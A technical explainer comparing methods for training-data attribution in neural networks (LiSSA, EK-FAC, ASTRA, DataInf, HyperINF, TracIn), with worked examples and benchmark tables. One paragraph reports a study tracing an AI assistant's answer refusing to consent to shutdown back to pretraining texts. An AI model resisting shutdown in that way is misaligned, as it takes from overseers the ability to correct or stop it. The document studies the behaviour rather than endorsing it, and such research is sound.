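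Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that the best step size for this kind of recursion was 1 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another, and that the quality of the attributions was very sensitive to the choice. They also explain that stopping early is risky because stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. In the two-parameter case with α = 0.1, the first ten terms of the series give a score of 0.545 for the first example and 0.535 for the second. The second example should score higher, and it does once the eleventh term is added.

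LiSSA also has to restart for every query, often taking thousands of steps each time. Schioppa and colleagues found that even for an image classifier with 800,000 parameters, LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower than their own method, not counting the six minutes their method took to prepare.

### Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

The Hessian contains two kinds of curvature. The loss curves as the model's outputs change, and the outputs themselves follow a curve as the parameters change. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the second kind by treating the outputs as linear in the parameters:

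$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_y J\big].$$

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The standard language-modelling loss is convex in the outputs, so G has no negative eigenvalues and G + λI is always invertible. The practical influence score is therefore ∇L(q)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z).

Heo and colleagues note that, for this loss, G also equals the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over gradients g whose labels come from the model's own predictions. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Warsaw" 0.3 after "Marie Curie was born in". The Fisher matrix weights the gradients for these two words by 0.6 and 0.3, regardless of which word the document contains. In practice, a program samples a word from the model's predictions and runs a backward pass for it.

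Some methods skip the sampling and use the gradients for the words in the training text, as in the two-parameter case. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which is convenient because attribution needs those gradients anyway. But it is a different matrix, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* warns that its properties are less favourable.

Neither substitute is smaller than the Hessian. Most methods for large models therefore also ignore interactions between layers, which leaves one square block of curvature per layer. Each block can be inverted separately, and the influence score becomes a sum of one score per layer, so researchers can see which part of the network an influence comes from. But for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the block is still the 1.1-petabyte matrix in the table.

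### Keeping only the steepest directions

Schioppa and colleagues approximate the Hessian using only its largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. They find these with Arnoldi iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, amplifying the components in the directions with the largest curvature (positive or negative). At each step, the algorithm makes the new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones by removing any overlap. After about 200 steps, it computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian restricted to the space these vectors span, and keeps those with the largest eigenvalues, typically 10 to 100. Each gradient can then be reduced to a short vector of its components along the kept eigenvectors, and influence is a dot product of two such vectors, with each term divided by the corresponding eigenvalue.

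The part that takes the most computation runs once per model, and took 15 hours on one four-core Google TPU for the image model with 300 million parameters. To test the method on a translation model, the researchers scrambled the translations in 256 of 4,096 sentence pairs, then ranked all the pairs by each pair's influence on itself, which tends to be high for outliers. The average precision in finding the scrambled pairs was 54% with 20 directions chosen by the method and 28% with 20 random directions. But on the image tasks, random directions did about as well.

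This approach discards the flat directions, even though the inverse magnifies them most. Schioppa and colleagues defend this by arguing that training mostly moves the parameters along steep directions, and that the noise in an estimated inverse grows as the curvature shrinks. Wang and colleagues restricted influence scores to steeper and steeper directions on two small image classifiers. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) dropped substantially, which suggests that the flat directions carry useful information as well as noise.

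### Two small matrices for each layer

K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, keeps all the directions but assumes that each layer's curvature has a simple structure. It starts from the factorised gradient, which at one token is gaᵀ, with a the layer's input and g the loss derivative at its output. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average over products of entries of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. K-FAC averages the two separately:

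$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[gg^\top] = A \otimes S.$$

The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. The inverse of this product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses. If V is the query's gradient for the layer, written as a matrix, the undamped answer is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

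For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, A and S together take 134 megabytes instead of 1.1 petabytes, and inverting them takes on the order of 10¹¹ operations instead of 5 × 10²¹.

K-FAC assumes that a and g vary independently, and its estimate can be wrong when they don't. For example, suppose a layer has one input and one output, where a is 2 and g is 0 on half of the tokens, and a is 0 and g is 2 on the others. The averages of a² and g² are both 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature at 4. But the gradient ga is zero on every token, so the true curvature is also zero.

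EK-FAC corrects such errors in part. It computes the eigenvectors of A and S, the columns of Q_A and Q_S, and expresses sampled gradients in terms of them. K-FAC takes the curvature in each resulting direction to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead measures the mean square of the gradients' component in that direction, which in the example gives the correct value of zero. With these measured values in a matrix Λ, the damped product is

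$$Q_S\Big[\big(Q_S^\top V Q_A\big) \oslash (\Lambda + \lambda)\Big]Q_A^\top,$$

where ⊘ divides entry by entry. In words, the program rotates the gradient, divides each component by its damped curvature and rotates the result back.

In a transformer, a layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and tokens in the same text are related. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* computes A and S as if the tokens were independent, but measures Λ on the gradients of whole sequences, so that the curvature along each direction is right on average. The approximation may still get the directions wrong, and it still omits interactions between layers.

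EK-FAC also needs memory to store its matrices. Bao and colleagues calculate that these hold three times as many numbers as the layer's weights when the layer is square, and 5.25 times as many when one side is four times as wide as the other.

Bao and colleagues compared the solvers on a very small language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. They scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries and used the conjugate gradient method as the reference.

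| Method | Rank correlation with reference | Preparation, once per model | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | (reference) | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 6 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.07 | 3.4 hours | 4 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 1.2 hours | 4 seconds |

At these speeds, EK-FAC takes less total time than the conjugate gradient method for five or more queries. The correlations measure only how well each method reproduces another solver's answer, not whether that answer predicts the results of retraining.

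### The first application to large language models

The image model of Schioppa and colleagues was the largest to which anyone had applied influence functions until 2023. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. It covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. For the largest models, the researchers also had to divide each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory.

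Because the inverse took so little computation, most of the work was in computing gradients for the candidate training sequences. The researchers tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to filter the corpus with TF-IDF, a standard text-search score that gives more weight to rarer words, and compute influence only for the 10,000 sequences that best matched the query. This is fast but favours sequences that share words with the query, so it can miss cases where a model has learned from texts related only in meaning.

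The second was query batching, in which many queries share one streaming pass over the training data. To fit the query gradients in memory, the researchers multiplied each layer's gradient matrix by the inverse curvature and stored a rank-32 approximation of the result. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this requires 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 64-fold reduction. The approximation caused negligible error in the scores.

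Batching allowed them to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about five billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some texts that were more influential than the ones they found. They estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, five million random sequences would include at least ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF filter.

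One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. But single sequences had little effect. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7, and no sequence exceeded that level for the eight queries whose scores the researchers plotted. The model seems to have learned these answers from many texts together.

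These scores were for pretrained models, but the assistant's answers came from a fine-tuned one. Bao and colleagues extended the method to trace a fine-tuned model's output to its pretraining data. They multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature of the fine-tuning loss, then by the inverse curvature of the pretraining loss, and compare the result with gradients from the pretrained model. This assumes that fine-tuning moved the parameters only a little. In the two pairs of models they checked, the parameters moved by at most 8% of the length of the pretrained parameter vector. A high score doesn't mean that a document supports the answer. When Dolly, a three-billion-parameter model, wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China, the most influential Wikipedia article among the candidates was about fortune cookies, but according to the article they are not a Chinese tradition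 and resemble a biscuit from Kyoto.

### Improving on EK-FAC

EK-FAC makes a fixed set of approximations, and spending more computation on it does not remove them. LiSSA can in principle get as close to the exact answer as anyone likes, but slowly. Wang and colleagues combine the two in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC's approximate inverse to correct the remaining error at each step:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \alpha (P + \lambda I)^{-1}\big[v - (\tilde G + \lambda I)s_k\big].$$

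Here P is the EK-FAC matrix, G̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from a batch, and the term in square brackets is the residual of the current estimate. If the iteration starts from zero with α = 1, its first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer.

Suppose that in the two-parameter case EK-FAC had estimated the damped curvatures as 5 and 2 instead of 5.5 and 1.5. Its scores would be 0.6 and 0.5, which are in the wrong order. One more step changes them to 0.54 and 0.625, close to the exact values of 0.545 and 0.667.

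In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, and one step size worked in all the settings where they compared its speed with that of the plain recursion. It predicted the effects of retraining better than EK-FAC in almost every setting. The gain was largest for an image classifier with convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC makes further simplifying assumptions. There, the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6 when they averaged the scores over several trained models. Their only language model was GPT-2, so whether the gain carries over to models with billions of parameters is an open question. ASTRA's extra iterations must also be repeated for every query. DataInf, designed with LoRA fine-tuning in mind, instead uses a simple closed formula that approximates the inverse more crudely.

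### What the damped formula estimates

Even a perfect solver would not make the formula equal to the leave-one-out effect, because a neural network still violates the assumptions of the derivation. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the two into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while the formula describes a change that starts from the trained ones.
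- Damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones.
- If training stopped early, retraining from the existing parameters also continues the unfinished training, which changes the model whether or not anyone removes an example.
- The formula is a linear approximation.
- The solver is inexact.

In their experiments on models ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer transformer, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. For the transformer, unfinished training contributed the most.

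The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense, whereas the first three mean that the formula is estimating something else. Bae and colleagues call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2,$$

where θˢ are the parameters at the end of training, converged or not. The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on the removed example z, and the third penalises moving far from θˢ. For a page that says Marie Curie was born in Paris, the formula therefore estimates how the existing model would change if it unlearned that page while otherwise staying as it is. A model that had never seen the page might have developed differently from the start.

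This response can differ greatly from the effect of retraining from scratch. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, influence scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the response but −0.55 with retraining. For a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.09. Noise may explain part of the mismatch with retraining, since Bae and colleagues removed single random examples, whose effects are usually tiny.

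They argue that the response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and in one respect better than retraining, because it leaves out the effect of training for longer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* checked EK-FAC against this response. On models of up to 810 million parameters, EK-FAC matched it about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than gradient dot products. But the paper did not test how well the response captures what happens in training, and it predicts that influence functions will miss non-local changes, such as the formation of a new circuit during training.

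## How does DataInf avoid inverting the Hessian, and where does it go wrong?

DataInf (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the inverse of one large curvature matrix with an average of many inverses that are easy to write down, one for each training example. It was proposed for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It needs no iterations and stores only gradients and their dot products. But an average of inverses can be very different from the inverse of an average, and DataInf's results are often close to those of the plain dot product between gradients, which it was supposed to improve on.

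### From one large inverse to many easy ones

Kwon and colleagues start from the damped influence score, treating each layer separately. For the curvature they use the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the n training gradients. Adding the damping λI to this average is the same as adding it to every term. DataInf then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)\right)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

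The only approximation DataInf adds is to replace the inverse of an average with the average of the inverses, which can be inaccurate even for ordinary numbers. For 10 and 1, the inverse of the average is 0.18, but the average of the inverses is 0.55.

Each matrix on the right-hand side is easy to invert. It multiplies any vector along g by λ + ‖g‖² and any vector perpendicular to g by λ, so its inverse divides by the same two numbers. The Sherman-Morrison formula expresses this as

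$$\big(g g^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lambda + \lVert g\rVert^2}\right).$$

With the query gradient q on one side and the gradient of training example k on the other, the score for one layer becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\,q^\top g_k - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(q^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right].$$

The total score is the sum over layers. (Kwon and colleagues use the opposite sign, so in their paper helpful examples have negative scores.) The first term in the brackets is the GradDot score. The second corrects for curvature by lowering the score of example k if its gradient and the query's both point the same way as many other training gradients.

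### What the formula costs

Taken literally, the formula requires a dot product for every pair of training examples. The algorithm avoids this by first building a single vector for the query,

$$s = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(q - c_i g_i\big), \qquad c_i = \frac{q^\top g_i}{\lambda + \lVert g_i\rVert^2},$$

and then taking the dot product of s with each training gradient. For L layers with D trainable parameters each, this takes O(nDL) operations and O(D) memory. The exact method takes O(nD²L + D³L) operations and O(D²) memory. For 1,000 training examples and a rank-8 LoRA module on a 4,096-by-4,096 layer (65,536 parameters), the exact method needs more than four million times as many operations as DataInf, and its matrix takes up 17 gigabytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the vector s.

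The saving over LiSSA is much smaller. Kwon and colleagues point out that LiSSA also reaches O(nDL) if it works only with gradients, and they compare DataInf with this faster version. LiSSA is still slower because it repeats the calculation at every iteration.

None of these figures includes obtaining the gradients. DataInf uses every training gradient twice, once to build s and once to compute the scores, and each new query requires a new s. At ten gigabytes per second, it takes nearly two hours to read through a 33-terabyte store of LoRA gradients for the Tülu mixture twice, although many queries can share the two reads. If the gradients aren't stored, each new batch of queries requires two forward and backward passes over the training data, whereas GradDot requires one.

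LoRA somewhat reduces the compute these passes need. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *DATE-LM* that the backward pass under LoRA takes about as much compute as the forward pass, because the program can skip the gradients of the frozen weights. The total is then about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, but the computation still uses all the frozen parameters. DataInf removes the matrix inversion, but retrieving the gradients takes as much work as before. In their work on LoRIF, Li, Le and colleagues also treat storing or recomputing gradients as a separate bottleneck from curvature.

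### Why DataInf keeps the dot product's ranking

In the two-parameter case, the training gradients are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the query gradient q is (1, 1) and the damping is 1. For the first example, c is 3/10, which leaves q − 0.3 × (3, 0) = (0.1, 1). For the second, c is 1/2, which leaves q − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5). The average is s = (0.55, 0.75), so the scores are 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 and 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. DataInf ranks the first example higher, as does the plain dot product, which gives scores of 3 and 1. The exact scores are 0.545 and 0.667, so the second example should rank higher.

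The error comes from the steep direction. The damped curvature there is 10 for the first example alone and 1 for the second, which contributes only the damping. The exact method divides by their average, 5.5. DataInf averages their reciprocals, 1/10 and 1/1, which is equivalent to dividing by about 1.8. An example with no gradient in a direction dominates this average because it contributes 1/λ, the largest possible value. Changing the damping does not help, because the first entry of s is always more than half of 1/λ. The first score is therefore always more than 1.5/λ, while the second is less than 1/λ.

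More training examples can make the problem worse. DataInf averages n inverses, one per example, and each shrinks vectors only along that example's gradient. The percentages by which the average shrinks a set of perpendicular directions therefore add up to at most 100%. If 1,000 training gradients were all perpendicular to each other, DataInf would shrink each of their directions by less than 0.1%, and its scores would be almost equal to the dot products divided by λ. The exact inverse can shrink all 1,000 directions strongly at the same time.

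DataInf does work when the training gradients share one dominant direction. Suppose two training examples have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), perhaps because they share an answer format but differ in content, and the query gradient is (3, 1). Their dot products with the query are 10 and 8, which hardly separate the two examples. With damping of 1, the exact scores are 1.4 and 0.4. DataInf gives 2.55 and 0.73, which are larger but in the same ratio of 3.5 to 1, because it removes most of the shared component.

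Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a layer with d parameters, the spectral norm of the difference between the two inverses (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector) is at most of order d², provided that the gradient entries and the damping are bounded. The bound in their proof also has λ³ in the denominator, so it grows as the damping λ shrinks. They conclude from the d² that DataInf is best suited to LoRA. For the rank-8 module above, d is 256 times smaller than for the full layer, so the bound is about 65,000 times smaller.

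They add that the bound may be pessimistic, and it is. Both inverses have eigenvalues between 0 and 1/λ, so the spectral norm of their difference is at most 1/λ for a layer of any size. The bound therefore does not show that the real error grows with d². A more convincing reason to prefer small modules is that DataInf can remove at most one direction in total, and modules with fewer parameters have fewer directions to correct.

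### The original experiments

Kwon and colleagues measured the approximation error on RoBERTa-large, a text model with 355 million parameters, which is small enough to compute the exact formula. They added LoRA to the value matrices of its attention layers and used four classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with 20% of the training labels flipped. They compared each method's scores with the exact values of the damped formula, computed layer by layer, not with the results of retraining. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, the correlation with the exact scores at LoRA rank 1 was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for the dot product and 0.45 for LiSSA. A correlation of 0.64 leaves more than half of the variance in the scores unexplained. DataInf's correlation generally fell as they raised the rank to 2 and 4, as their analysis predicted.

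DataInf was much faster than the exact method. On QQP, a set of question pairs, computing 4,500 influence values on one GPU at rank 4 took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with LiSSA and more than three hours (11,279 seconds) with the exact method. At rank 8, the researchers left out the exact method because it took more than 18 hours on MRPC.

Kwon and colleagues also used the scores to find the flipped labels, assuming that mislabelled examples raise the loss on correctly labelled data. DataInf did better than the dot product and LiSSA on all four tasks, and about as well as the exact formula, sometimes better. They suggest that the exact formula may do worse because correctly labelled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that DataInf approximates influence well.

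The language-model experiments used the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-13B-chat and three artificial datasets. In one, the model transforms a sentence, for example by reversing its word order. The other two contain simple arithmetic problems, with and without written reasoning. Each dataset has ten classes, such as ten kinds of transformation, with 90 training examples and ten test examples per class. The score for each test example was the share of the 90 highest-ranked training examples that belonged to its class. A random ranking would average 10%.

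| Dataset | Dot product | DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Arithmetic without reasoning | 25.8% | 99.9% |
| Arithmetic with reasoning | 25.8% | 99.6% |

LiSSA often failed to converge on these tasks. The large gain on arithmetic is consistent with a shared dominant direction, since all the problems have a similar form, but the paper does not test this explanation.

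A training set of 900 examples is tiny for fine-tuning; the Tülu mixture is about 1,000 times larger. Retrieving examples of the same class is also only a proxy for influence, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody removed the retrieved examples and retrained the model. The classes are also easy to tell apart. In the sentence dataset, each kind of transformation had its own chatbot name in the prompt, so a search for that name would have found the right examples. The fine-tuned model answered only 20% of the arithmetic problems correctly without reasoning and 31% with it, so a training example from the right class had not necessarily taught it to solve that kind of problem.

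### The same datasets with other models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, repeated the class test with two seven-billion-parameter models. They reused the sentence dataset and the arithmetic dataset with reasoning, and added a simple alternative, representation similarity, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts and needs no gradients. The table shows their results beside the original ones, again as the share of top-ranked examples from the right class.

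| Dataset and model | Dot product | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, Llama-2-13B (original) | 98.5% | 99.7% | not tested |
| Sentences, Llama-2-7B | 12.6% | 24.4% | 98.3% |
| Sentences, Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 21.1% | 98.8% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-2-13B (original) | 25.8% | 99.6% | not tested |
| Arithmetic, Llama-2-7B | 85.1% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 68.0% | 100% |

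The dot product did well on sentences and badly on arithmetic in the original experiment, and the reverse in the new one. DataInf was no longer near-perfect on sentences, and on Mistral it did worse than the dot product on both datasets. The outcome evidently depends on the model or details of fine-tuning, so the original results are a poor guide to how DataInf will do elsewhere.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also mixed 20 harmful examples into benign fine-tuning data and tried to trace harmful answers back to them. When the harmful examples made up half of the data, DataInf's top-ranked example was harmful 92.5% of the time on both models. When they made up 8%, this fell to 7.3% on Llama and 10.0% on Mistral, about the same as guessing. Representation similarity stayed at 96% or above.

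Like the original experiments, these tests measure how well a method finds similar texts, which favours representation similarity. LoRIF's comparison on another model showed that the examples that look most relevant may not be those that change the model most. But Li, Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. On sentence transformations and texts labelled by emotion, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models than those chosen by the influence methods, though on arithmetic there was little difference.

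They give three explanations for the failures. One is that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum of the loss, a known problem for influence functions. Another is that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful or on benign examples moved Llama's parameters equally far from the original model, but only the harmful examples broke its safety training. An influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

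Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that influence scores are close to dot products because a large model's Hessian has low rank compared with its size, which makes (H + λI)⁻¹ close to I/λ. That approximation holds in most directions, but not in the directions that affect the scores. Suppose the two-parameter case had a million more parameters whose gradient entries were all zero. The damped inverse would equal I/λ in all but two directions, but the exact scores would still be 0.545 and 0.667. Low rank alone therefore does not make curvature irrelevant, and the averaging of inverses better explains why DataInf's scores resemble dot products.

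In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong (2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in a controlled classification setting.

### A larger benchmark

Jiao and colleagues tested DataInf on more realistic amounts of data. In one task, fewer than 100 unsafe conversations were hidden among 10,000 harmless ones, and each method had to rank the unsafe ones highest. In another, the methods had to find the training examples that support a fact. To keep the methods from just matching words, they replaced names in the supporting examples, for instance Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned a false fact. For the first task, the table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores less than 0.01. For the second, it shows the share of supporting examples among the top 50. Both models have about one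 billion parameters.

| Method | Unsafe data, Pythia | Unsafe data, Llama 3.2 | Facts, Pythia | Facts, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.466 | 0.465 |
| DataInf | 0.563 | 0.552 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.465 | 0.485 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.584 | 0.686 | 0.493 | 0.584 |
| Representation similarity | 0.672 | 0.759 | 0.376 | 0.552 |

DataInf scored almost the same as the dot product, within 0.01 in three of the four columns. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients and uses no curvature, did better in every column. This suggests that on these tasks the length of the gradients hurt the results more than the missing curvature did. Even EK-FAC, in principle a much better approximation, gained little over the dot product in finding facts.

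Jiao and colleagues then moved to an eight-billion-parameter model, but DataInf did not scale to it in their set-up. They attribute its earlier use on a 13-billion-parameter model to the extremely small datasets in the original experiments.

### HyperINF

*HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2024) goes back to inverting the averaged curvature, but makes the matrix small enough to invert. The gradient of a LoRA matrix with d rows and r columns has rd entries, so its full curvature matrix is rd × rd. HyperINF treats the r columns as if they were separate samples of one d-entry vector, and builds a single d × d matrix for all of them. At rank 16, this matrix takes 1/256 of the memory of the full one. The approximation is exact only if the columns are independent, follow the same distribution and average to zero, assumptions that Zhou, Fan and Jaggi call idealised.

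They invert the damped matrix A with Schulz's method, which improves an estimate X of the inverse by repeating

$$X_{t+1} = X_t\,(2I - A X_t).$$

Each step squares the error I − AX, so convergence is very fast once the error is below 1. For a single curvature of 5.5 and a first guess of 0.1, the next three estimates are 0.145, 0.174 and 0.1815, and the exact inverse is about 0.1818.

In a test on random matrices with between 512 and 4,096 rows, Schulz's method always converged to a small error, while DataInf's error grew with the size of the matrix. This test was unfavourable to DataInf because random vectors share no dominant direction. Schulz's method needs more matrix multiplications, but they don't always make it slower. On a GPU, HyperINF, which uses Schulz's method, was slightly faster than DataInf and about four times as fast as LiSSA, though on a CPU it was the slowest of the three.

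Zhou and colleagues repeated the search for flipped labels on six GLUE tasks at rank 16. On average, the 20% of the data that HyperINF ranked most suspicious contained 58% of the flipped labels, compared with 52% for DataInf, 50% for the dot product and 36% for LiSSA. They also selected 20% of the training data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on four reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 48.1% with HyperINF, 47.1% with DataInf, 46.9% with the dot product and 46.1% with random selection.

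They also compared the scores with the results of retraining, which Kwon and colleagues had not done. They sorted the training examples by score, divided them into five groups, and retrained the model without each group in turn. If the scores are accurate, the rank correlation between the groups' average scores and the resulting changes in loss should be close to 1.

| Task | Dot product | DataInf | HyperINF |
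|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −0.99 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| MRPC | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| QNLI | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| QQP | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| RTE | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | −0.10 | −0.90 | 0.70 |

DataInf's correlation with retraining averages 0.02 over the six tasks, against 0.57 for HyperINF. With only five groups, swapping two neighbouring groups in the ranking changes a correlation by 0.1, so the individual values are very imprecise. Still, the SST-2 results suggest that finding flipped labels can be a misleading proxy for agreement with retraining. DataInf found more of the flipped labels there than any other method, 75% of them in the top fifth, but had its worst correlation with retraining. HyperINF's better inverse does not reduce gradient retrieval, because HyperINF also needs every training gradient, first to build the matrix and then to compute the scores.

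## What does TracIn save by following training steps, and what does it still need?

DataInf and HyperINF reduce the computation needed to invert a curvature matrix. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes TracIn, which doesn't use such a matrix. TracIn follows the training run and adds up how much the loss on the query fell at each step that used a given example. It therefore doesn't need training to reach a minimum, as the derivation of influence functions does. But TracIn needs gradients from several points during training, while influence functions need them only from the end. Hammoudeh and Lowd accordingly class TracIn as a dynamic estimator and influence functions as static.

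### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that step t uses a single example z. It moves the parameters by −η_t∇L(z, θ_t). If the movement is small, the change in the query's loss is roughly the dot product of the movement with the query gradient, so the loss falls by

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The one-parameter model with loss ½(θ − z)² shows how accurate the formula is. Let θ be 0, the training example 4, the query 2 and the learning rate 0.1. The two gradients are −4 and −2, so the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.8. The step moves θ to 0.4, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.28, a fall of 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.01, the predicted fall is 0.08 and the actual fall is 0.0792, so the error is a hundred times smaller. On a classifier of handwritten digits with 240,000 parameters, Pruthi and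 colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes at single steps.

In its ideal form, the method would use the actual falls. The scores of all the training examples would then add up to exactly the total fall in the query's loss between the start and end of training. But real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide the fall at one step among the examples in a batch. The approximation solves this problem because dot products add up. Each of the B examples gets its own term:

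$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\, z\in \mathcal{B}_t} \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

TracIn's score differs from the leave-one-out effect. Removing one of two identical pages may change nothing, but TracIn credits each page with the fall in loss at the step that trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues count this as an advantage. It helps someone who wants to divide credit among sources, but not an engineer who wants to know what deleting a page would do.

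### Using saved checkpoints

The full sum requires the query's gradient at every step that used the example. Either the query is fixed before training starts, or someone has to replay the whole run. Pruthi and colleagues avoid this with TracInCP, which uses K saved checkpoints. They assume that training visits every example once between two checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant in that interval:

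$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_i).$$

In an invented case with two parameters and three checkpoints, two pages, A and B, compete for the credit for the answer "Paris".

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Query gradient | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Term for A | Term for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
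| 2 | 0.1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | | | 0.61 | 0.701 |

Page B has the larger total, although A's term at the last checkpoint is ten times as large as B's. By then the model has already learned from B, so B's gradient is small. The totals are in units of loss, and a fall of 0.7 in loss roughly doubles the probability of the answer.

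TracInCP computes every example's gradient at every checkpoint, so its scores don't reflect the order in which training used the examples. It can also score a text that was never in the training set, by estimating the effect of training on it at those checkpoints.

Pruthi and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints where the loss is falling steadily, and more of them where it falls fast. They advise against taking them at the very beginning of training, when the loss fluctuates, or after convergence, when the gradients are tiny. On the digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of the run agreed better with the full sum than scores from the last checkpoint did.

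### Fewer layers and shorter gradients

Besides using the first-order formula and checkpoints, the paper saves work in a third way, by using only some of the layers, often just the last. The backward pass can then stop at that layer, which cuts the total from six operations per parameter and token to about two, mostly in the forward pass. The gradients also have far fewer entries.

Researchers disagree about which layer's gradients to use. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that later layers suffer from cancellation: individual examples have large gradients that mostly cancel out, so the weights change little and scores from those layers would overstate influence. The paper proposes using the word-embedding layer instead. A text has gradients there only for the words it contains, so comparing two texts involves only the words they share. This saves memory,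 but the backward pass has to run all the way to the first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve TracIn's scores, and concludes that cancellation doesn't reliably predict how well a layer will work.

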